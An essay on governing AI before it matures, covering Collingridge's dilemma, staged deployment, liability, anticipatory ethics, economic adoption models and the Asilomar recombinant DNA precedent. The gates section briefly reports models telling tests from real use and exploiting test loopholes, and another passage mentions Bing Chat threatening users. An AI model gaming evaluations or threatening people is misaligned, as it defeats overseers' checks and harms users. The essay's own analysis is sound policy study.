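# Governing AI before it matures: ethics, staged deployment and accountability during the transition

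## The problem of timing

AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions meant to direct how companies build AI systems and how everyone else uses them. Regulators developed most of its methods for products that change slowly. A drug or a type of aircraft stays much the same for years, which gives doctors, engineers, insurers and courts time to learn how it behaves. The most capable AI systems change faster. Developers, the companies that train AI models and decide on their release, give millions of people access to a model and replace it within months.

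Legislators who want to protect the public from an immature AI system have to decide when to act. A law written for the current model may cover a product that is no longer sold by the time the law takes effect. But the next model may be no more mature, and while legislators wait, schools, hospitals and firms build their work around whatever is on sale.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem is older than AI. Its best-known version comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham. He argued that while a technology is new, people could still change it cheaply, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify trying. By the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) quotes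 him in its discussion of AI: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen."

The motor car illustrates both parts of the problem. *From Ethics to Law* (Chesterman, 2023) recounts that a Royal Commission studied the risks of cars on Britain's roads in 1906 and concluded that the main one was dust. Scientists did not explain how car exhaust produces smog until the 1950s, and transport now accounts for about a quarter of energy-related carbon dioxide emissions. By the time anyone could identify these harms, towns, jobs and daily habits depended on the car. Collingridge calls this entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and interests that makes a technology hard to change.

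Some technologies become more deeply entrenched than others. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling's review of Collingridge's work, lists the features he found in inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. AI only partly fits this list. Developers replace models quickly, but companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments. Investors with that much at stake have a reason to resist any rule that would leave the data centres idle.

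Collingridge also blamed competition, because rivals racing to improve one design stop looking at alternatives. Shen's *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* extends this argument to states. Governments that compete over AI stretch "national security" to cover export controls, subsidies and data reviews, and in Shen's view the rivalry distorts what regulators in one country can learn from another. A technology can therefore become harder to change for reasons that have little to do with the technology itself.

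Later experience does not bear out the dilemma in its literal form, which would make control impossible. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found a good deal of success. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road and later cleaned them up. Once scientists understood how exhaust does its damage, regulators could write limits for any engine, old or new. Parson found control slower and more contentious where the mechanism of harm was still unknown, where the harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, and where one name covered a loose collection of techniques. He puts artificial intelligence in the last group. He also concedes a large condition, that catching up late counts as success only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

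Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. He put little faith in prediction and advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to remedy. He called the cost of the remedy the "control cost", and recommended keeping several technical options open so that no single one became indispensable. Chesterman says this is not easy either, because it risks acting too late.

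### Slow law and thin evidence

Discussions of AI often conflate Collingridge's dilemma with two other problems. One is the pacing problem, which is that law changes more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of legal institutions that makes the dilemma worse. Adam Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, regards the dilemma as little more than a restatement of the pacing problem. That seems wrong, because even if a parliament could solve the pacing problem by passing a careful law in a week, its members would still not know what the technology was going to do.

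The difference in speed is large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human oversight, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week. These numbers rest on evidence published before December 2025, so they describe models that developers have since replaced. The experts who measure the field also have trouble keeping up. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow, so they began publishing updates in between.

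The other related problem is the evidence dilemma, a term from the same international report. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma includes a risk that Collingridge's formula leaves out. He describes how technology becomes hard to change, but a bad rule can also become hard to change once officials and companies have organised themselves around it.

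### When a system counts as mature

A system is immature when its record does not yet let people predict its behaviour in use well enough to write stable standards, price insurance and settle liability. The transition period runs from a technology's first use until its record makes such predictions possible.

Maturity in this sense develops gradually, and a system can lose it. Parson's account of nuclear power and civil aviation shows that knowledge of the risks is poorest just after engineers make a significant change, because the change creates new ways to fail that nobody can fully analyse in advance. That knowledge improves as operators gain experience with a stable, standardised design, including small failures that warn of large ones, but a redesign undoes some of the progress.

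AI developers redesign their systems so often that little experience with any one version accumulates, and tests do not make up for that lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Abilities are also uneven. A system that answers graduate-level science questions may fail to count the objects in a picture. A model could therefore have a long enough record of summarising documents for an insurer to quote a price for that use, but no useful record of running a company's servers.

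A technology that keeps changing in this way may never mature, though it might if progress slows. According to the international report, it is plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. Waiting for the technology to settle is a plan for only the first of these. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes that, with no agreed path to plan for, governments need arrangements that work across several possible futures.

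### Four ways of starting early

People who call for early action may mean ethical research, voluntary standards, new institutions or binding law. These differ so much in the burdens they impose and in how easy they are to reverse that an argument for one often doesn't support another.

Ethical research is the cheapest approach, since it requires only some salaries. It includes anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's moral problems before they arise. It binds nobody, and a mistaken paper does little damage. Critics usually complain that it stays vague. Chesterman found that virtually all statements of AI principles written since 2018 cover the same six themes (human control, transparency, safety, accountability, non-discrimination and privacy), and that their drafters put far less work into defining what these mean in practice.

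Companies have to do more to meet voluntary standards, including running tests and perhaps delaying a product. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they planned to manage risks as their models grew more capable. A company can rewrite such a document whenever it likes, so it can easily fix errors but also drop its promises.

A government can also build institutions before it knows which rules it wants. It can hire technical staff, fund a testing body or set up a channel for reporting accidents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers across the world, calls on policymakers to create arrangements for developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to report evidence about risk. Institutions cost money and are awkward to close,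 but a competent agency can revise its view of a danger without waiting for a new law.

Binding law is the hardest measure to reverse. Repealing a statute usually takes another statute, and by then firms have paid to comply with the first. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that early efforts to regulate cyberspace sometimes went too far, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more broadly that the urge to legislate tends to be stronger than the case for it. Bans on research offer some support for this view. Chesterman notes that when the United States restricted stem cell research in 2001, its scientists fell behind their colleagues abroad, and Parson adds that researchers easily got around poorly drafted bans on cloning and stem cells. But binding laws vary widely. A duty to report accidents is also binding, yet it could supply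 the information that Collingridge thought was missing at the start, and if it proved mistaken, it would have created some needless paperwork.

### Stages, gates and liability

Staged deployment is a way to gather information while people can still act on it. A developer or regulator first limits a system to a few users, narrow powers or a single setting, and widens its use only if the results are good enough. The test or decision between stages is called a gate. A gate works only if someone states beforehand what evidence is needed to pass it, and someone is able to stop the system from moving to the next stage without that evidence.

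The regulatory sandbox, which Britain pioneered in 2016 for financial technology, puts the same idea into legal form. A firm tries a new product on real customers for a limited time under agreed conditions, with lighter rules, less risk of enforcement action and continuing guidance from the regulator. Commentators credit the scheme with giving London an early lead in the industry, though commercial success is weak evidence of safety.

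Gates have particular weaknesses when applied to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability may go undetected. The results of a small trial may be out of date by the time of general release, because the developer may be offering a different model by then. Passing a gate can also be irreversible, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, cannot recall the copies.

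Liability applies after someone has suffered harm, when a court decides who must pay, whereas gates, like licences and bans, apply beforehand. Liability requires less foresight, because the judge has an actual injury to examine, and it operates even where the legislature has done nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) illustrates this with the case of Robert Morris, whom American prosecutors charged over the worm he released onto the early internet in 1988. Where formal rules are missing or unclear, oversight falls largely to the courts, which apply existing tort, contract and criminal law.

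Relying on liability leaves a good deal to chance. Judges can act only once something has gone wrong, and, as Chesterman observes, which disputes happen to reach them may push the law in an unhelpful direction. While AI is immature, courts also have little established practice against which to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and insurers have few past losses from which to calculate premiums. Compensation doesn't help much when the injury is irreversible or larger than the company's assets. Liability is a poor substitute for deployment gates where the worst outcome is very bad, but it is still necessary because some faulty systems will get through any gate.

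### Five questions for comparing cases

People have governed a number of technologies before they matured, with mixed results. Five questions make it possible to compare one case with another.

1. What did people know at the time? The commissioners of 1906 look foolish only to someone who has heard of smog. A fair judgement of an early decision depends on the evidence then available, including evidence that people had and ignored.

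2. What did they decide early? A government that funds research has left nearly everything open. One that passes a ban has not.

3. Who controlled the gates? It may be the developer, a regulator or an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. According to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, the companies and governments best placed to restrain AI are the ones that least want to, which is a reason to ask who could have said no and what it would have cost them.

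4. Who answered for harm? The person who opened the gate and the person who paid for the accident are often different, and sometimes nobody pays.

5. How did they revise the rules? Parson argues that controls adopted under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten, loosen or change their scope as knowledge improves. He would give technically competent bodies more authority to make those changes, and he admits the price: it moves decisions away from elected lawmakers and makes it harder to say who is accountable for them.

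## The arguments for starting early and for waiting

Even ethical research, the way of starting early that takes the fewest resources, has opponents. Some philosophers think that studying the ethics of technologies nobody has built yet wastes effort and misleads the public. Others reply that with AI there is no sensible alternative to starting early. Legislators face a similar dispute, with higher stakes, whenever they are asked to regulate a harm that has not happened.

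### The trouble with "if and then"

The best-known criticism comes from the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, complained that ethicists were debating immortality, mind-reading machines and global abundance as though all three were on their way. He found that their arguments repeatedly began with a conditional and ended by demanding action now, as if the condition had already been met. For example, if scientists could halt ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing people, but it does not follow that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

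Two of his objections carry over to AI. One is that these arguments rely on credulity, because they move from "nobody has shown this to be impossible" to "we must prepare for it". The other is that ethical concern is scarce, so attention given to implausible futures is taken from technologies already changing people's lives. His example was deep-brain stimulation, in which electrodes in a patient's brain can alter movement and mood at the flick of a switch. He thought it deserved the attention that imaginary mind-reading machines were getting.

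Nordmann accepted some extrapolation, such as warnings about global warming, because these warnings assumed no new capabilities or scientific breakthroughs and people had first checked that the trend was real. For technology, he proposed examining research that already has funding and questioning the visions used to justify it.

Nineteen years later his scepticism has a mixed record. He criticised a workshop whose draft minutes suggested that paralysed patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. The minutes noted that these patients had gone from spelling at 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. The projection was too optimistic but not absurd. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that let paralysed patients communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, somewhat less than half the speed of ordinary conversation.

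Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Nordmann was right that failing to rule something out does not make it likely. But following his advice would have kept ethicists in 2007 from studying advanced AI, which his own rule about funded research would direct them to study today.

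### Anticipation within a horizon

Defenders of anticipatory ethics concede much of this. They recommend the approach only for technologies that meet four conditions: progress is rapid, the gap between a discovery and its use across society could be short, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and someone can influence those outcomes beforehand. Human cloning did badly on the last condition because ethicists could advise on whether scientists should proceed but could do little to change how the procedure worked. AI developers, by contrast, choose how their systems behave, so an ethicist with a specific worry can ask them for a specific change.

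The condition about the gap is the most disputed. Its defenders point out that a company can put a new model into software people already use by issuing an update, and that by 2010 Facebook could apply a research finding about predicting clicks for 700 million users within months. But people may ignore a tool delivered this way, or take years to reorganise their work around it.

Defenders of starting early propose limiting speculation to a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now about AI and the institutions that will use it. Within this horizon, an ethicist extends today's systems in plausible ways, assumes society stays roughly the same, and asks what hazards and opportunities would arise, without predicting which future will come about. AI agents, for example, may remain too unreliable for most work, match a competent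 office worker, or do far better. In each case, she can ask what would happen when they entered an economy dominated by a few large platform companies. One likely hazard is that agents run by those companies would further concentrate the companies' power. That gives designers a reason to build agents that serve the user, even if nobody knows how capable the agents will become.

This method is meant to answer four complaints, but it answers some better than others. One complaint is that taking very powerful AI seriously does the companies' marketing for them. The reply is that saying what would follow from a capability does not mean claiming that the capability is coming. That is correct, but Nordmann complained that writers and readers lose track of the "if", and careful phrasing in a journal won't stop a newspaper from dropping it.

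Critics also say that work on future harms draws attention away from present ones. Defenders answer that attention is not a fixed quantity, and that whether one cause crowds out another is an empirical question. Nordmann asserted that attention is scarce but did not measure it. Still, research budgets and parliamentary time are limited even if public concern is not, so the complaint is stronger against a proposed bill than against a philosophy paper.

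The charge of technological determinism is that ethicists infer a technology's effects from its design and forget how people will use it. There is plenty of evidence for this, including predictions that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers and that synthetic media would wreck elections, both of which turned out to be much too simple. The conditional method answers this complaint well because it treats a feature of a system as making an outcome more likely in a given setting, which allows for people to intervene.

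It is less effective against the complaint about poor forecasting. A minister given a list of hazards without probabilities cannot tell which one to deal with first. Some defenders also extend the horizon to AI that would transform every sector of society, because the same companies would probably build such systems using similar methods. But if every sector changes, the ethicist can no longer hold society fixed, and the method loses the constraint that made it credible.

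The philosopher Armin Grunwald offers a reasonable compromise. He accepts speculation about future technology as exploratory philosophy, but not as applied ethics, provided that its practitioners make clear what sort of knowledge it rests on. Others object that a severe enough outcome can justify preparation even when it is unlikely. They are right, but someone still has to estimate how unlikely the outcome is, which is hardest for the most distant possibilities.

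### What an early audit changed

Defenders of anticipatory ethics point to one main success. They argue that discrimination by machine-learning systems has done less damage than the early literature gave reason to fear, because researchers exposed the problem and pressed companies to fix it.

The best-known piece of that research is *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by gender and skin type. They found a difference between groups that a single figure for overall accuracy had hidden. No program got more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong, but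 the error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

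The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity made a difference. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, those two companies should have improved too. This isn't proof, because the first round didn't test their programs, which may have started out worse. The three original companies also knew what the test looked like and could have tuned their products to it. On balance, the research probably led to much of the improvement on this task.

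This falls well short of showing that early research kept discrimination by AI low across society. Low adoption would also limit the damage, and some damage may be hard to see. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, while subtler biases in its word choices and associations persist. An accurate face-recognition program can also help police discriminate more efficiently.

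*Gender Shades* audited products already on sale, so even Nordmann would have had little reason to object to it. It supports early measurement better than early speculation. The success of early research is also hard to demonstrate, because if the research prevents a harm, the absence of that harm will make the research look unnecessary. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, dismissed policy on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem", citing a lack of massive evidence.

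### The case for waiting

One argument for waiting is that if a legislature regulates AI before the main harms are known, it may spend its effort on the wrong one. A law based on the Royal Commission's finding of 1906, for example, would have addressed dust but not smog. The legislature may even make matters worse by assuring the public that the problem is under control.

Early rules may also protect the companies that already dominate the market. Compliance has a large fixed cost, which a company with a legal department can absorb but a new one may not be able to. Officials drafting the rules also consult established companies rather than new ones. A rule that describes how today's products work can shut out a safer product that works differently.

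The benefits lost to regulation are real but hard to see, because a patient who would have recovered with a treatment that nobody developed doesn't know it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites several studies in which AI tools raised productivity, especially among less skilled or less experienced workers. It also cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Researchers have made a similar argument for driverless cars, estimating the lives that early adoption would save.

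Governments may also have more time than they think, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it, and the slow process of organisations learning to use those products. Factory owners took roughly forty years to get the full benefit of electric power, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, and most slowly in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, the huge number of people using AI systems every week shows how widely companies have distributed the tools, not how deeply anyone depends on them.

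Adam Thierer turns these considerations into a default rule that he calls "permissionless innovation". Under this rule, people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that policy based on worst cases will prevent the best outcomes, and that courts, existing consumer law and public pressure can deal with problems when they arise.

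The case for waiting is serious, but parts of it support less than its advocates suppose. Implant patents fell after a change in liability, the remedy that opponents of early rules usually prefer, so waiting for the courts can discourage innovation too. Slow diffusion gives governments time to catch up with harms that grow as organisations come to rely on AI. It protects much less against misuse, because a criminal with access to a dangerous model can use it before organisations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to make society more resilient and to reduce uncertainty, partly by requiring more transparency.

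Thierer's rule also leaves a practical difficulty. Somebody has to produce the compelling case, and most of the relevant facts belong to the companies.

### How much evidence to demand

Casper and colleagues argue that if governments wait for strong evidence, they may never get it. In February 2023 Bing Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's search engine, began threatening some users. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other harms go unrecorded because they are hard to study in a laboratory. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. The large majority of computer science academics have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money.

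They also compare today's calls for evidence with earlier ones. A cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy said much the same in 1990. The comparison is striking but unfair, because the alarm turned out to be justified in both cases. People who doubted alarms that came to nothing will have used similar words, and a historical test would have to count those cases too.

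Their main argument does not depend on the history. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor evidence can be a good reason to delay a ban but is a reason to hurry with a label, because the label produces evidence.

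They list fifteen measures of this kind. Developers would register their most capable models, report serious incidents, commission outside risk assessments and keep records of their safety practices. Courts could then compare one developer's records with another's. The requirement to keep records matters because lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, where an opponent might find them. By their count, the European Union had nine of the fifteen fully in place in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each had one, a government institute to study AI.

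Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the cost. They call the risk from requiring registration "practically negligible", which is plausible if a large company only has to fill in a form, but an independent assessment of a model costs much more. They argue that developers could bear even the heavier duties because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry them out, but these are the companies that critics expect such rules to protect. Exempting models that cost little to train would help smaller firms, though training cost is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

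The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. The seventeen academics whom Casper and colleagues criticise most sharply asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. They too wanted a registry and incident reports, though they did not say what role regulators should play. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, argues that building government capacity is worthwhile whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the law should compel companies to supply information or let them decide.

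### A constructed example

Invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a new kind of AI system has a 20% chance of causing harm that would cost society 100 units. A rule passed now costs 5 units and prevents half the harm. A rule passed later costs 20 because firms must rebuild their systems, but the government adopts it only if the harm appears.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
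|---|---|---|
| Pass a rule now | 5 + 0.2 × 50 | 15 |
| Wait, and the late rule averts 60% of the harm | 0.2 × (20 + 40) | 12 |
| Wait, and entrenchment cuts that to 20% | 0.2 × (20 + 80) | 20 |
| Require reports now, so that the late rule still averts 60% | 1 + 0.2 × (20 + 40) | 13 |

If the late rule works well, waiting leads to a smaller loss than acting early, because there is an 80% chance that the government will never need the rule. If entrenchment has weakened the late rule, waiting leads to a loss of 20, the same as having no rule at all. Acting early and waiting lead to equal losses when the late rule averts 45% of the harm. So people who agree entirely about the danger can still disagree about when to act, because they disagree about how much a government could do later.

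A reporting duty that costs 1 and keeps the late rule effective brings the total cost to 13. That is worse than waiting if the late rule would have worked without the duty, and better than both waiting and the early rule if it would not. Where entrenchment is the danger, the duty is the cheapest choice for any probability of harm between 2.5% and 40%, so choosing it doesn't require a precise estimate. Above 40% the early rule is cheaper, and below 2.5% the duty costs more than it saves.

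The example leaves out most of what makes the real decision difficult. Nobody knows the probability or the size of the harm. The example assumes that the early rule always averts half of the harm, but a real one might aim at the wrong target, become entrenched itself or discourage a useful product. It also assumes that the late rule comes in time to avert some of the harm, which would not be true in a sudden catastrophe. The calculation adds up losses regardless of who bears them, and it treats a certain loss of 20 as equal to a one-in-five chance of losing 100, which few people would accept if the loss included lives. It also assumes that the government learns about the harm at the same rate whatever it does.

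### What economic models add

Economists have built models that relax the last assumption, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they relax it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes everyone a little more confident that none is coming.

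In this model, a sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster now, multiplied by the chance of being unable to switch back and by the long-run harm of being stuck with the technology. Waiting lowers the chance of a disaster, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where the damage would be least and extend use gradually.

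Acemoglu and Lensman work through an example in which the initial chance of disaster is 20%, a disaster takes an average of twenty years to arrive if one is coming, and half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The estimated chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after twenty years without one and 3% after forty. Complete adoption should take about forty years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost sixty if it adds 1.8.

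In the published version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a better technology should spread more slowly if the damage it could do is large. This is partly because they assume that a technology's capacity for damage grows along with its usefulness. Faster growth also makes future benefits so large that a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

Private companies would move faster than this, because they bear only part of the damage, and they might start in the most dangerous sectors if those were the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on an unregulated market by closing the most dangerous sectors to the technology until a set date. The estimates of forty or sixty years rest on inputs that are largely guesses, so they shouldn't be treated as forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge "a huge amount of uncertainty" about those inputs.

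The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Gans instead assumes that people can discover a harm only if the technology is in use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods, and a government that discovers harm in the first can stop use in the second if adoption is reversible.

Suppose, to put numbers on his model, that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that the harm would cost 4 in each period if it exists, and that a benefit next period is worth 10% less than one now. A government with no prospect of learning should allow the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. One that can learn from use should allow it up to about 39%. At 30%, for example, it loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it expects to gain 0.63 in the second, when it will either continue safely or stop. (The draft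 of January 2024 prints the general threshold with a sign error, and these figures follow from its expression for the government's payoff.)

Gans finds that when adoption cannot be reversed, even a government that is optimistic about AI may do best to begin with partial use, so Acemoglu and Lensman's case for caution applies again. But a moderately pessimistic government may also want to accept the risk of some use in order to learn more about AI.

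Gans's result also depends on the kind of harm. In his model, the government can tolerate the damage once in order to learn about it, and the damage becomes apparent within one period if everyone uses the technology. The harm from smog took far longer to become apparent, and after a large enough disaster the lesson would be useless. Gans focuses on harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and largely sets catastrophe aside. In another paper, he finds that liability after the fact outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios.

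Neither assumption about learning fits AI well. Developers discover some dangers by testing a model before release, but others appear only in use. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) consider a third possibility, in which use by a limited number of people can reveal the harm. They also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that a regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

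That second assumption undermines the economist's usual remedy, a tax equal to the expected damage. Two developers facing the same tax will respond differently if one privately thinks the danger is imaginary, and the regulator can't tell which one does. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule produces the best outcome in their model without requiring the regulator to know anyone's beliefs. The regulator first decides whether a system may go straight to the public or must undergo a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either approves the system or withdraws it.

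The rule depends on how many users a trial needs. At one extreme of the model, a tiny sample reveals everything and testing does society almost no harm. At the other, only release to the whole population is certain to reveal the effects, so a small trial may find nothing. Fraud or bad medical advice could show up among a thousand users, but political polarisation or the loss of entry-level jobs might not show up until millions of people were using the system. By then, the regulator may have the legal power to withdraw it but be unable to do so in practice.

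## Recombinant DNA: strict rules first, relaxed as evidence came in

In the 1970s a small group of biologists chose to begin with strict rules on their own research, before it had hurt anyone. Recombinant DNA technology has since matured, so we can now compare those rules with what happened.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In 1973 and 1974, some of them feared that a bacterium altered this way might acquire a cancer gene, a toxin or antibiotic resistance, then infect a laboratory worker and spread to the public.

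### The pause of 1974

Alarm about recombinant DNA began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a doctoral student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, and strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, recounts that Mertz's instructor, Robert Pollack, insisted to Berg that the experiment must stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz gave up the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and with another of Berg's students they soon put frog DNA into *E. coli*.

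In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research.

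Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to one in 1939, when physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, although many scientists protested. The pause was modest, covering a small part of the field and lasting about seven months.

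### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 people from fifteen countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants wanted most recombinant DNA research to go ahead behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. Protection should be strictest at first and change as people learned more. The organisers sorted experiments into four classes of risk and listed a few that nobody should attempt yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They admitted that they knew little about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the laboratory.

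The meeting's most useful idea was biological containment. Scientists would create strains of bacteria that could barely live outside a laboratory, in addition to shutting them in with filters and air locks.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. The Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* notes that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the guidelines' four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations, and P3 added airflow into the laboratory so that less could drift out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets.

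Three levels of biological containment applied to *E. coli*. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 meant a weakened version that, for example, needed nutrients scarce in nature or died in sunlight. EK3 meant an EK2 strain whose weakness scientists had also confirmed in animals or people.

Every experiment with *E. coli* needed a level of each kind. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, shows how to find the right pair, using DNA from a bird as an example.

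| What the scientist works with | Containment required |
|---|---|
| A mixture of fragments from all of the bird's DNA | P3 and EK2 |
| One fragment, at least 99% pure, with evidence that it carries no harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| A single clone grown from the mixture, thoroughly studied and with sufficient evidence that it is free of harmful genes | P2 and EK1 |

The mixture needed the strongest precautions because it might include a dangerous gene that nobody knew about. The scientist knew beforehand what evidence was required to move to a lower level.

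For most scientists, the rule for experiments on a mixture of DNA from a primate amounted to a ban. It required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3, but by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, and there were few P4 laboratories.

Singer explains that the drafters set the levels high because their estimates of the danger were speculative. They would lower a level only when they had substantial new information, and promised to review the guidelines at least once a year. This put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a weaker rule, and some reassuring evidence was not enough. The virus SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and millions of people had received it in the 1950s without any apparent harm. Scientists who wanted to use SV40 to carry foreign DNA into animal cells still needed a P3 or P4 laboratory.

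### How the committee relaxed the rules

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which drafted the guidelines for NIH, first met the day after the Asilomar conference. Its fourteen original members were all scientists. By July 1976 the committee included David Hogness of Stanford, who had signed the 1974 letter and was doing recombinant DNA research himself. The committee asked for lay members that year, and NIH appointed a professor of government and a bioethicist. In 1978 NIH enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment.

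The committee advised the director of NIH, who made the decisions. Each university also had its own biosafety committee, which from 1978 had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the local community.

The most important evidence for relaxing the rules concerned K-12. In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the strain was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. NIH did not relax the rules until December 1978, after it had published two drafts of the changes, sent the second to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. The new rules generally lowered containment levels and exempted the safest experiments.

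It also made further changes easier by letting anyone propose an amendment. NIH would publish each proposal at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public and voted. Talbot found that NIH had revised the guidelines about every three months since then, mostly by exempting more experiments and lowering containment levels for others.

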